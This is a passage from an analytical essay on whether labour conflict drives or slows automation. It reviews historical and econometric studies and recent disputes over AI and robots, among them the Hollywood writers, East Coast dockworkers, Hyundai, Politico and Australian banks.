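Fallows agreed that Noble had overstated how far NC oppresses and deskills workers, but the 1983 survey he cited showed that small shops did not have most of the equipment. He pointed out that a large factory can contain several job shops, although Kuttner had said he meant small firms. Fallows thought Kuttner's description might become more representative because the smallest plants were increasing their share.

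The survey undermines Kuttner's claim that large plants were a minor exception. It doesn't show whether he was right about small ones, because it counted machines, and neither he nor Noble had figures on who programmed them. Noble partly agreed with him about small plants, writing that managers in smaller shops, and in some larger ones, were using CNC to draw on operators' knowledge. The president of one tool company, with fifteen years' experience of NC, also told the *New York Times* that hiring semiskilled operators had never worked for his firm.

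If these accounts are typical, price competition did not force small firms to take control away from machinists. It may have encouraged firms to leave machinists in control, because they could prevent expensive mistakes. A large manufacturer, however, could spread the salaries of specialist programmers over many machines and might value uniform procedures more.

Some firms went further than GE did at Lynn. Forrant (1996) describes a plant with no supervisors on the shop floor, where teams decided the order of jobs and took responsibility for quality and deadlines. At another plant, which made surgical implants and medical instruments, teams of machinists handled scheduling and hiring and directed the purchase of new machinery for their areas. Both plants paid quarterly cash bonuses for improvements. These plants show that such arrangements could survive for a time, but visits to working plants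 miss the firms that tried the same thing and closed.

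## Do strikes and unions speed up or slow automation?

Visits to a few plants cannot show whether labor conflict usually speeds up or slows automation, so historians and economists have turned to patents, robot sales and surveys of thousands of workplaces. Their findings seem to conflict, partly because they measure different outcomes: whether machines arrive, which kind arrives, and what happens to the workers. A union that fails to keep a robot out may still save the jobs of the people who worked next to it, so a study of robots and a study of jobs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same union.

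### The self-acting mule

In the early 1820s, Lancashire mills used spinning mules, machines that drew out and twisted cotton on hundreds of spindles at once. A skilled man still had to guide part of each cycle by hand. Parliament legalized unions in 1824 by repealing the Combination Acts. Mule spinners struck that year and the next, and their employers hired the inventor Richard Roberts to build a mule that would not need their skill. He patented it in 1825.

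Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, trace spinners' weekly pay over the decades around Roberts's invention of the self-acting mule. Pay had not risen before the invention, so employers were not reacting to an earlier rise in wages. Afterwards, pay on the hand mules fell, and the self-acting mules created lower-paid jobs. Employers may still have expected strikes to lead to pay rises, and Aurich and Dittmar accept that this expectation is part of how strikes could prompt invention.

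The machine did not give employers the workforce they had hoped for, because somebody still had to watch it and manage the assistants, called piecers, who joined broken threads. Spinners kept this job and became known as minders. Because minders supervised the piecers, mill owners needed fewer overseers, and the spinners' union had a position worth defending. Lazonick (1981), in *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique*, notes that employers tried and failed to undermine this arrangement, as did the piecers, who had their own reasons to resent it. His figures for hourly earnings in the 1890s imply that a minder in Oldham made about twice as much as a senior piecer.

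Falling pay and a secure position are compatible if the fall in pay came early. Aurich and Dittmar find that pay in the cotton industry's better-paid jobs fell by more than 30% relative to other jobs after 1824 and recovered a little after 1844. Lazonick's evidence comes mostly from the second half of the nineteenth century, when the union was well established.

The mule therefore supports operaismo's account of where machines come from more than its account of what they achieve. A strike led directly to the invention, much as Marx said, but the spinners stayed, partly because their employers wanted cheap supervision.

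### Strikes and patents from 1790 to 1849

Other inventions have similar histories. In 1834 E. C. Tufnell, a writer on trade unions, blamed a strike by wool carders for the wool-combing machine that replaced them. When the engineer William Fairbairn faced a boilermakers' strike in 1837, he "determined to do without them" and mechanised riveting. Another writer observed in 1836 that inventors had been working on one such problem for 24 years, but most eagerly when manufacturers faced a strike or the threat of one. The historians Nathan Rosenberg and Tine Bruland used cases like these to argue that industrial conflict directed invention. But cases chosen because they fit the argument don't show how often strikes led to no invention, or how often inventions came without strikes.

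Aurich and Dittmar matched more than 500 reports of strikes in *The Times* between 1790 and 1849 to patents in 21 industries. Each additional report in a year went with about 1.8% more patents in that industry. In textiles after 1824, the figure was about 4.2%, so ten extra reports would go with roughly 50% more patents. (The paper's introduction gives 7.6%, but its regression results don't support that figure.) Patents rose in the same year as the strikes or the year after, and a burst of patents did not predict strikes the following year. This makes it less likely that workers were striking against the new inventions.

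The repeal of the Combination Acts helps to separate cause from effect because legislators did not intend the surge in union activity that followed. Francis Place, the main architect of the repeal, expected unions to "fall to pieces" once nobody persecuted them, and the bill passed with almost no public attention. If Parliament had legalised unions because they were already growing stronger, it would be hard to separate the effect of the law from that of the growth.

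The link between strikes and patents in textiles barely changed when Aurich and Dittmar also allowed for changes in output and wages, which they did for the smaller number of industries with usable records. Outside textiles, the link weakened after 1824, even though unions had become legal there too. The effect of legalisation must have depended on something particular to textiles, perhaps that its machines were fairly easy to improve. Strikes also had no clear relationship with the most important inventions, defined as the 5% with the most later references.

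Aurich and Dittmar stress that the lag between patenting a machine and installing it in a mill was usually long and varied a great deal, and they found no clear evidence that strikes affected investment. Their result concerns the supply of labour-saving designs. An employer with docile workers could buy a design prompted by a strike at another firm, so conflict could matter to the industry without appearing in the records of most firms that mechanised.

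Aurich and Dittmar also sorted 38 textile jobs into 13 whose workers had organised before 1824 and 25 whose workers had not. After 1824, patents shifted towards the jobs without unions, especially in years with many strikes. One would expect the opposite if employers wanted inventors to weaken the unions directly. Aurich and Dittmar attribute the shift to employers expanding the kinds of work that less organised people, many of them women and children, could do. That would help employers avoid unions, but they report separately that strikes in a particular job did encourage inventions aimed at that job. The records give wages but not the number of people in each job, so they can't be used to work out how many workers employers replaced.

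### Breaking the machines

Some workers attacked the machines themselves. From 1811 the Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England, broke knitting frames, shearing frames and power looms. The government sent troops and made frame-breaking a capital crime. In the Swing riots of 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, which did work that had employed them through the winter.

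Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth studied the Swing riots by comparing places where geography made labour-saving machinery more or less useful. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2020) point out in *Robots and Worker Voice* that the machines caused the unrest in this study, whereas Marx had unrest leading to machines. Finding riots and threshing machines in the same counties would not show which caused the other, and the same difficulty affects every modern comparison of unions and robots.

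The causes of the attacks are much more certain than how long they delayed the machines. Luddism did not stop the mechanisation of textiles, since Roberts's mule and a surge of textile patents followed within 15 years. But national patent counts would not show a delay of a few years in one county. Measuring that would require dated records of machines in districts that rioted and in similar districts that did not. Caprettini and Voth's comparison explains where riots broke out, but not how the machines spread afterwards.

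The ribbon loom is a better-documented case of delay. Bans kept it out of parts of Germany for decades. The law supported the loom's opponents, whereas the British government sent the army against the Luddites. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that resistance delays a machine longest when a government sides with the workers.

### Strong labour rights and industrial robots

Researchers can now count machines directly, because the International Federation of Robotics records robot sales by country and industry. In 2013, carmakers had about 100 robots per thousand employees in France and Japan, but 40 in the Netherlands. In *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, Presidente (2022) asks whether labour law and unions account for such differences.

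His explanation begins with equipment that a firm cannot resell. A press that stamps one model of car door is worth little to anyone else. Once the firm has paid for it, workers who refuse to run it can threaten the whole investment and so demand higher wages. Economists call this hold-up. In Presidente's model the wage is

*w* = *β*[*R* − (1 − *σ*)*K*]

where *R* is revenue, *K* is the cost of the equipment, *σ* is the share of that cost the firm loses if production stops, and *β* is the workers' bargaining power, between 0 and 1.

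Suppose revenue is 200 and the equipment costs 100. If the firm could resell all the equipment (*σ* = 0), workers with a bargaining power of 0.3 would get 30, and workers with 0.5 would get 50. If it could resell none (*σ* = 1), they would get 60 and 100. Stronger labour rights therefore cost the firm 20 when it can resell the equipment and 40 when it can't. The robots in the model need no workers, so workers can't threaten to leave them idle. This makes robots most attractive where labour is strong and equipment is hard to resell.

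Presidente tested whether strong labour institutions went with more robots particularly in industries where equipment was hard to resell, using data on 35 rich countries and 18 industries from 1993 to 2015. He found this pattern for constitutional labour rights, the strength of employee representation and the share of workers covered by union agreements, but not for union membership, the most obvious measure of workers' strength. On the three measures that showed the pattern, these industries bought 0.2 to 0.4 more robots a year per thousand employees, relative to an average industry, in the highest-scoring countries than in the lowest-scoring ones. That is a large difference, given that the average across his data was about 0.5.

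In the same industries, total investment was about a quarter lower in countries whose constitutions protected labour rights. Most equipment needs people to run it, so hold-up discourages firms from buying it. On this evidence, strong labour institutions slow investment in machines that workers use and speed up investment in machines that replace them. Both effects make it harder for bargaining power to keep people in production.

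Presidente also examined whether strike-prone industries bought more robots as electronics became cheaper, using strike frequency in the early 1990s, before most of the robots arrived. In rich countries, a 10% fall in the price of semiconductors was associated with about 60 more robots a year, or 14% of average annual purchases, in industries where unusually many workers had struck.

This evidence for operaismo is fragile, although it seems direct. Presidente counted total robots rather than robots per worker, and three of his strike measures are also totals. A big industry will tend to have more strikers and to buy more robots when prices fall, whether or not the two are connected. Days lost per worker, the only strike measure that adjusts for size, had no effect. Presidente suspects this is due to poor data on the number of workers, and he may be right, but industry size would explain the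 pattern equally well. The result for the number of strikes also becomes too uncertain to count as evidence if one allows for links between industries in the same country.

Presidente has also changed his estimate of how much institutions matter overall. In a 2019 draft, he estimated that they explained three times as much of the variation between countries as the ageing of the workforce did. The 2022 version, which covers more countries, finds that the two explain roughly equal amounts. He says the evidence is not necessarily causal, because data on whole industries cannot show what individual firms were responding to.

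### Elected representatives and new technology

Surveys of individual workplaces avoid some of these problems. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) uses a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 European workplaces with at least ten employees. About a quarter had a union, a works council (a body elected by employees, with legal rights at the workplace) or similar employee representation, and 7% used robots. Compared with others of similar size, age, industry and country, workplaces with employee representation were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use software that analyses data to improve production or services.

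Representatives' influence over training, working hours and the organisation of work, together with how well information circulated, accounted for the connection between worker representation and the use of new technology. Past strikes did not explain it, and it did not depend on how much say representatives had over dismissals. The connection was stronger in countries that set wages centrally, where a workplace committee has little influence on pay. Belloc and colleagues conclude that representation makes new technology easier to use, because workers who expect fair treatment are more willing to share what they know and learn something new.

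A survey taken at one moment cannot rule out that the arrival of robots prompted workers to elect representatives. Italy offers a cleaner test because workers there gain the right to set up a representative body once their firm has more than 15 employees. Firms just above and just below that threshold should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden difference probably comes from the right itself. Belloc and colleagues found no significant difference in robot purchases, but firms above the threshold were 6 percentage points more likely to acquire advanced digital tools, and they trained more workers. Hiring, departures and job growth were about the same on both sides.

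This study is the closest this literature has to an experiment, and its results don't support the idea that employers adopt robots because workers organise. But they apply only to small firms, and a firm of 16 people may have no use for an industrial robot whatever its workers do. The results also change somewhat with the statistical method.

The digital tools are not a reliable stand-in for today's AI. Belloc and colleagues called them "software-based artificial intelligence" in their 2020 draft. They dropped the label in the published version and warned that managers may have understood the question broadly, so some could have had ordinary software in mind.

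German works councils have stronger powers than most of these bodies. They can object to a dismissal, and only a labour court can overrule them. They also share decisions on working hours and workplace monitoring. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, followed 17,721 production workers at 718 plants, some of which installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They paired each worker at a plant that bought robots with a similar worker at one that did not, in the same industry and with the same kind of representation. This let them compare the effect of robots at plants with and without a works council.

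At plants with a council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs there if the plant bought robots than if it did not. Workers at robot-buying plants without a council had no such advantage, and after three years they were about one percentage point less likely to have a job anywhere. Workers aged 55 and over gained most from a council because they found it hardest to get new jobs. Councils also protected the pay of older workers and those in routine manual jobs, mostly by preventing cuts.

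Councils seem to have influenced which robots plants bought, but they did not stop plants from buying robots. Plants with councils bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. They also had a larger share of workers in training than other plants. The gap was normally about 5 percentage points, and it widened to about 15 points around the time the robots arrived. Findeisen and colleagues reason that a firm that cannot easily dismiss people has less to gain from a robot that barely outperforms them, so it waits for one that raises output substantially.

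Plants with councils tend to be larger, more productive and better paid than others, and matching workers by plant size removes only part of this difference. The comparison also covers only people who had worked at their plant for at least two years, so it cannot show whether a council that protected them made it harder for others to get hired. *Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) finds that when technology changed in industry, unions widened the gap between workers with secure positions and those without, although this did not carry over fully into unemployment.

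Set out by outcome, these studies contradict one another less than their headlines suggest.

| Setting | Do more machines arrive? | Which kind? | What happens to workers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English textiles, 1790–1849 | More patents after strikes; adoption unknown | More designs for jobs without unions | Pay falls in the better-paid jobs |
| Rich countries since 1993 | More robots where labour rights are strong | Less of other equipment | Not measured |
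| European workplaces, 2019 | Slightly more robots where workers have representatives | More data tools as well | Not settled by a single survey |
| Italian firms near 15 employees | No clear change in robots | More digital tools | More training, no clear change in jobs |
| German plants, 2015–2018 | Councils do not hinder robots | Better robots | More keep their jobs where there is a council |

Researchers sometimes confuse why firms automate with how automation affects workers. An earlier German study by Dauth and others found that robots displaced fewer workers in regions with more union members. Presidente calls this hard to reconcile with his own argument, but he was explaining why firms buy robots, while Dauth's group was measuring what happened to workers afterward. Unions could easily lead firms to buy more robots and also reduce the number of workers those robots displace.

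### Costly labour without conflict

Firms may automate simply because labour is expensive or hard to find, in which case unions and strikes would matter only by raising pay. The best test is to look at places where pay rose without strikes.

*Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders, using records of robot imports from 1992 to 2021. A 10% rise in the minimum wage made plants about 8% more likely to adopt robots, relative to the average. Few plants adopt robots, so the absolute change is small. If 50 plants in a thousand would otherwise have adopted them, an 8% increase means 54. Fortune (2026) describes a similar result from Germany, which introduced a minimum wage in 2015. The plants most likely to respond with robots were those with many people doing simple, routine manual work.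 The American study did not follow the workers, so it does not show whether they found other jobs.

Higher wages alone can thus lead employers to adopt robots, without a strike or the threat of one at the plant. Operaisti could answer that workers often win minimum wages through political struggle, which is sometimes true. But then "struggle" includes any process that raises wages, and the theory no longer predicts that employers automate to break up a particular group of workers, which is what set it apart from ordinary economics.

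*From Shares to Machines* (Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues, 2026) describes common ownership as another cause of automation. Large investment funds often own shares in several firms that hire from the same local workforce. Suppose two such firms employ 1,000 people each, and one could expand by hiring 100 more. If the extra demand for labour raises local pay by a dollar a day per worker, the expansion costs the other firm 1,000 dollars a day. An owner with a stake only in the first firm would ignore that cost, but one with equal stakes in both would count it in full and would therefore pay more for a machine that made the hiring unnecessary.

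To test this, Emmens and colleagues looked at mergers between investment funds, which suddenly give firms more owners in common for reasons largely unrelated to the firms' production methods. Firms that began sharing owners with local rivals for labour became about 22 percentage points more likely to patent an automation technology, an increase of roughly half. Their employment also grew more slowly. Common ownership had no effect when the firms hired in different places.

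This account does not depend on workers resisting. The finding also challenges the idea that competition forces firms to automate, since these firms turned to automation because their owners had less reason to let them compete for workers. At least some automation therefore results from weakened competition. A government could reduce it by limiting common ownership, without asking any firm to fall behind. However, the evidence is about patents at large American companies, and Emmens and colleagues did not separate firms that also competed for customers from those that did not.

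Labour scarcity also encourages automation, as expected. Research by Danzer and others found that an influx of low-skilled workers led to fewer automation patents but left other patents unchanged. Plentiful labour made inventors less interested in replacing it, much as low pay had kept Marx's stone-breakers from being replaced by machines.

Costly labour is only part of the explanation, however. In Aurich and Dittmar's data, higher wages in one year predicted more patents in the next, but strikes predicted patents even after they controlled for wages. Wages and strikes both seem to have mattered in English textiles. Presidente's results cannot separate the effect of wages from that of disruption, since strong labour rights raise wages and give workers more power to disrupt production. The European survey gives little support to either explanation. Strikes made no difference, and the link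 between representation and technology was strongest where local representatives had least influence on pay.

The evidence for operaismo includes one strong case, in which conflict directed invention in an industry that was mechanising quickly, had newly legal unions and could put together a new design within about a year. More generally, modern evidence supports only a modest version of the theory, not its wider claim that struggle sets the pace of technical change everywhere. Employers automate for several reasons, and strikes are neither the most common nor the best documented of them.

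### What resistance can slow

Very little of this evidence suggests that more powerful workers can hold back automation. Higher pay leads firms to adopt more robots. Strong labour rights are associated with more of them, and elected worker representatives at best leave the number unchanged. Belloc and colleagues mention a partial exception, a study by Genz and others in which German works councils reduced the use of digital technologies. But the effect reversed at plants where many people did physically demanding work, perhaps because workers there were glad to hand some of it over.

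Unions have often sought job security rather than slower automation. American dockworkers in the 1960s accepted mechanisation in exchange for job security, a bargain that the labour-law blog OnLabor cites as a model. The German results suggest that such bargains can work and may cost firms less than expected, because training and better equipment offset some of the cost of job security. A union that seeks such a bargain will not show up in the statistics as slowing automation, regardless of how much it helps its members.

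How much works councils protect workers depends on the labour market. Findeisen and colleagues found that councils made little difference where replacements were hard to find, because firms kept their workers anyway. Scarce labour gives employers a reason to automate but also a reason to keep the people they have. Councils mattered most where workers were easy to replace and so had the least individual bargaining power and the greatest need for protection.

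Over a longer period, automation can weaken the unions that negotiate over it. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, studied regions in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. The share of workers in unions fell where robots spread fastest. Employment moved from the industries that installed the robots to others where unions had always been weak, while unions did not clearly weaken within the industries that installed them. Operaisti expected displaced workers to find new leverage in their new jobs, but by 2018 workers in these regions had not yet built the unions to use it.

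This also complicates comparisons between countries. If robots reduce union membership, a country that automated early may have few union members partly as a result, and a researcher who later compares union membership and robot use could miss an effect that unions originally had on robot adoption. Presidente partly guards against this by measuring strikes before the robots arrived and by relying on constitutional rights, which change slowly. The order of events matters more to the workers themselves. A union that waits until the machines are in place may find that many of its members have left for other jobs, and the agreements that protected German and American workers came from organisations that existed before the machines arrived.

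## What disputes over AI at work have decided

Economists have decades of data on robots, but workers and employers have been fighting over generative AI only since about 2023, so most of the evidence comes from individual disputes. Screenwriters, dockworkers, car workers, journalists and bank staff have all tried to influence how their employers use AI or robots. The results vary widely. Journalists at one publisher forced it to drop two AI products, while staff at an Australian bank saved 45 jobs, but the bank later cut more than 1,000.

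### Hollywood's writers

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a few months before the contract between the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the studios expired. Henerson (2026), writing in the guild's magazine, recalls that studios were already looking for ways to give more work to fewer writers. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the guild demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material for them, and that nobody train AI on work covered by the guild's contract. Writers went on strike in May 2023 and settled in late September.

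The writers won their first two demands. According to the WGA's (2023) summary for its members, AI cannot write or rewrite "literary material", the contract's name for scripts and similar work, and its output does not count as source material. A company must tell writers if it gives them anything AI-generated. It cannot require them to use AI software, though they may choose to with the company's consent. The guild did not win a ban on training AI on writers' work and only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already forbids it.

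The clause on source material protects writers' credit and the rights that go with it. Suppose a studio generates a rough script with AI and hires a writer to fix it. If the rough script counted as source material, the studio could treat the writer as having merely adapted it. Under the agreement, the studio keeps any saving from working faster, but the generated script does not reduce the writer's credit or rights. In the earlier example of two techniques, N was profitable only because it weakened the workers, and this clause removes that kind of gain.

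In 2026 the two sides agreed on a new contract within weeks (Fortune, 2026), and just over 90% of voting members approved it. The contract keeps the 2023 protections and adds one on AI training. According to the WGA, a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The company does not have to agree to anything. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the guild's summary "fairly light" on AI.

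A more urgent problem for writers in 2026 was their guild's health fund. Their industry was shrinking, so fewer of them had jobs that paid into it, and the guild concentrated on getting at least $321 million more for it. The AI clauses do not oblige studios to hire anyone, so an ordinary staffing rule may do more for jobs. It makes studios employ two writers during production in addition to the head writer, and from 2027 it will also cover many pay-television and high-budget streaming series.

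The contract runs until May 2030, a long time in AI development. Actors ratified their own four-year contract in June 2026, with further AI protections. The studios had proposed the extra year for stability, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

### A worker for every crane

In October 2024, 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) stopped work for three days at ports on the US East and Gulf coasts. Employers wanted more freedom to automate and argued that American ports were falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. According to The Maritime Executive, the union had declared that it would not accept automation or even semi-automation.

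The strikers went back after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. But the truce depended on the two sides settling the question of automation by 15 January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and they did so a week early. The threat of a second strike was serious because employers can't move the work of unloading Savannah's cargo overseas. The contract also covers about 35 ports, so none of them can undercut the others by ignoring it.

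The union had to give up its opposition to semi-automation. Ports gained more leeway to introduce new technology, but they must hire workers when they do, and they cannot fully automate. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* gives more of the terms. Employers must have at least one union worker for each gantry crane of the two main types used in container yards. The worker can operate the crane remotely but must oversee the whole handling process. Employers may not use AI or other automation for clerical work. The union can request an audit of technology already in place.

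If software let one person run four cranes from a control room, a port without this contract would save three wages. A port that has signed it would save none, so the software would be worth buying only if it also moved containers faster or more safely. The rule allows technology that raises output but discourages technology whose main benefit is a smaller crew.

The pay rise, however, gives employers a stronger reason to automate, because by the end of the contract they would save $63 instead of $39 for each hour of an operator's work they replaced. Panzieri distinguished higher wages from control over production, and the dockworkers got some of each. The crane rule stops employers from acting on the stronger incentive, but only until the contract expires in September 2030. They will then negotiate over automation with a workforce that costs them much more.

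The penalty for breaking the contract may also be too small. An employer may have to pay $10,000 a day into a fund that pays dockworkers, which is about what 20 operators cost for an eight-hour shift at $63 an hour. An employer that wrongly replaced 30 operators would still save money if it paid the penalty once a day, though it would also have to deal with an angry union.

### Humanoid robots at Hyundai

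Hyundai Motor owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid robot. It plans to start using humanoid robots at its US plant in Georgia in 2028 and gradually extend their use to other factories. In June 2026, its South Korean union was preparing to threaten a strike to win job protection before the robots arrived (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*).

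Workers then struck for 60 hours in total, including their first full-day strike in ten years. Industry sources put the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Hyundai's own estimate was "more than 1 trillion won". Even the lower figure shows that the company still depended heavily on the workers the robots might replace.

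On 25 August the two sides reached a tentative deal, and members were due to vote on it on 31 August. It would raise monthly base pay by 100,000 won (about $72) and included large bonuses. Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 production workers over two years, starting with 200 in the second half of 2027. The company said both sides regarded AI and robotics as essential to its "future competitiveness and survival", and would share information about new projects and respond jointly to changes in the industry.

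*로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026), an article in the Korean outlet Newsway, describes the deal as a compromise between the pace of the factory's transformation and job security. None of the deal's reported terms caps the number of robots or sets an earliest date for their arrival. The 500 hires are partly meant to fill gaps on the shop floor, so the workforce could still shrink if more than 500 people leave.

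The promise to inform the union is the kind of concession Panzieri distrusted. It may give the union early warning, but it does not let it refuse a robot. Hyundai also plans to use the robots first in Georgia, where a strike by the Korean union would not stop the line. If they work well there, the union will be bargaining over a proven technology the next time it negotiates.

It is hard to say how much of the strike was about robots, because pay was also in dispute and the settlement is much more specific about pay.

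### A clause on human review at Politico

The journalists' union at the American news organisation Politico won contract terms on AI before the dispute began. Its first contract, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

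Politico then published AI-generated "Live Summaries" of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate without notifying the union or having anyone edit them. One used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the company's own style guide prohibits, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations*. In March 2025 Politico launched a second tool, which wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. The reports cited Politico journalists' work but received no editorial review.

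The union took the case to an arbitrator, a private judge who settles contract disputes between employers and unions. He ruled in November 2025 that Politico's use of both tools had broken the agreement. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the union's account of the ruling, quotes him as saying that AI, as Politico used it, "cannot yet rival" human output if accuracy and accountability are the baseline. After months of negotiation, the company agreed in 2026 to shut down the report tool and never to bring back the summaries.

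Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision, but also told staff in a statement that "we must adapt quickly", citing new AI news apps and competition for readers from Google, Apple and Meta (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). This argument from competitive necessity fits the case badly, because Politico sells expertise to subscribers and reports with serious mistakes could have damaged its business whether or not a union objected.

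The arbitrator's remark about quality applies to the tools in dispute as they worked at the time, and AI has since become far more accurate. The contract would still require Politico to give notice, bargain and maintain human oversight even if its next tool made fewer mistakes than its journalists. Politico can introduce other AI products if it follows this procedure. The union filed its first grievance in August 2024 and waited 15 months for a ruling, long enough for a company to replace a tool several times.

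### Australian banks

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's four largest banks, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. It said that a new "voice bot", software that answers telephone calls, had reduced the number of calls reaching staff. The staff knew otherwise because they were answering the calls. Their union, the Finance Sector Union, says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls.

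The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because, it says, the bank would not share its call figures. In August, with another hearing coming up, the bank reversed the decision. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologised and let the 45 people choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another post and leaving with a redundancy payment.

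The staff disproved management's case with the sort of practical knowledge that Alquati found at Olivetti, but they won no rule about later uses of AI. By September 2026, the bank had cut more than 1,000 jobs that year by the union's count (Information Age, *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts*, 2026). The bank, which had just made a record annual profit of $11 billion, replied that more than 500 of the people affected had moved into other roles.

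The other large banks made cuts too. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) put the total for all four at about 6,000 jobs cut or due to go since September 2025. ANZ accounted for 3,500 of them in a year when its profit rose by 23%. National Australia Bank (NAB) postponed 1,500 layoffs from before Christmas to late January. The cuts are a defeat for bank staff, but it is unclear how far AI is responsible, because the union also blames offshoring and the banks give few details.

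Ed Husic, who chairs the parliamentary committee that questioned the banks in November, called NAB's plan "frankly disturbing" because it hit the technology, risk and compliance divisions so hard. Replacing the staff who check a firm's systems can also mean relaxing oversight.

### What employers can still gain

Each of these settlements removes some of the employer's possible gains from AI and leaves others. None keeps AI out of a workplace altogether.

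| Dispute | Gain the employer loses | Gain the employer keeps | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screenwriters | Using generated drafts to reduce writers' credit and rights | Faster work by writers who choose to use AI | Shapes use |
| Dockworkers | Running several cranes with one worker, automating clerical work | Cranes that work faster or remotely | Bans some uses until 2030 |
| Hyundai | Recruiting nobody while it prepares for robots | Smaller crews as workers leave, robots abroad | Compensates workers |
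| Politico | Publishing AI text that nobody has reviewed | New tools, after notice and bargaining | Shapes use, closes two products |
| Commonwealth Bank | Savings from 45 redundancies | Savings from later job cuts | Delays some cuts |

The writers' and dockworkers' agreements are the most useful for judging competitive necessity, because they bind many competing employers at once. A studio that follows the AI clauses does not lose out to another that has signed the same contract. Politico's contract binds only Politico, so if readers turned out not to mind unreviewed AI news, rivals could offer it more cheaply, and Politico's managers would have a stronger case for changing the contract.

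Industry-wide agreements also have limits. A film company that never signed with the guild can generate scripts with AI without restriction, and the studios could face competitive pressure if audiences accepted the results. Ports are better protected because cargo has to land near its destination. The theory of competition predicts this difference, but neither agreement has lasted long enough to test the prediction.

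### Automating strikers' jobs

Most of these workers relied on a strike or the threat of one. That threat would be much weaker if an employer could automate the strikers' work during a strike and never take them back. It is not yet clear whether US law allows this. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the OnLabor blog, explains the problem and proposes a rule.

Under American law, if workers strike over an unfair labour practice, meaning an employer's breach of labour law, the employer may not permanently replace them with people or machines. If they strike for better pay or conditions (an economic strike), the employer may hire permanent replacements. The Supreme Court accepted this in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio & Telegraph Co.*, reasoning that an employer must be able to carry on its business. But when the employer takes strikers back, it may not exclude some of them for reasons such as being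 the most active union members.

Nearly thirty years later, in *NLRB v. Fleetwood Trailer Co.*, the Court held that an employer who refuses to reinstate strikers must show "legitimate and substantial business justifications". It mentioned in passing that a job might have disappeared for a good reason unrelated to the strike, such as greater efficiency. Lower courts have since let employers refuse to reinstate strikers whose jobs were no longer economical. Another court ruled against an employer that hired permanent replacements in secret, because the secrecy suggested a plan to break the union.

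None of the cases that Gantt discusses settles who would win the following hypothetical dispute. A hotel's desk clerks strike for higher pay. In the second week, the hotel installs an AI check-in system, and when the strike ends it tells the clerks that their jobs no longer exist. The hotel would say that the system is cheaper, and the clerks would say that the hotel had shown no interest in it until they walked out.

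Gantt proposes that courts should presume that automation begun during an economic strike is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The hotel might show that it had already automated much of its work before the strike, or that a cheaper system had since come onto the market. If it argued that the strike proved people were expensive, it would also have to show which costs had risen and why automation made more sense than before.

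The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than Gantt suggests, because employers also hire replacement workers only once a strike has begun, and *Mackay* allows this. A judge might reasonably ask why the hotel may give a clerk's job permanently to another person but not to a machine. A possible answer is that a replacement worker can join the union and strike later, while a machine removes the position for good. Courts would have to decide whether this difference matters under a statute written long before AI.

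A court applying Gantt's rule would have to decide whether an employer automated to save money or to defeat its workers, the same question that historians of the self-acting mule and numerical control have faced. Unlike Noble, the court could order the company to hand over its emails and cost estimates. But the rule would cover only automation begun during a strike, so an employer could avoid it by preparing the system beforehand or by waiting until a few months after everyone had returned.

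### Measured savings or fear of falling behind

The disputes suggest that managers often act before they know how much AI saves, though one might expect them to know roughly if competition forces firms to adopt it. Commonwealth Bank declared 45 jobs redundant while calls were rising. Information Age also reports that the Swedish payments company Klarna rehired some customer service staff after replacing them with chatbots, and that IBM rehired staff after using AI to replace much of its human resources division.

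Managers in the British factories that Barry Wilkinson studied were no better informed. But reversals are memorable, and a few of them do not show how often AI saves money. These reversals also date from 2025 or earlier, and a chatbot's failure then is weak evidence of what current systems can do. A firm that adopts a fast-improving technology too early may be making a sensible bet, as the Air Force may have done with numerical control.

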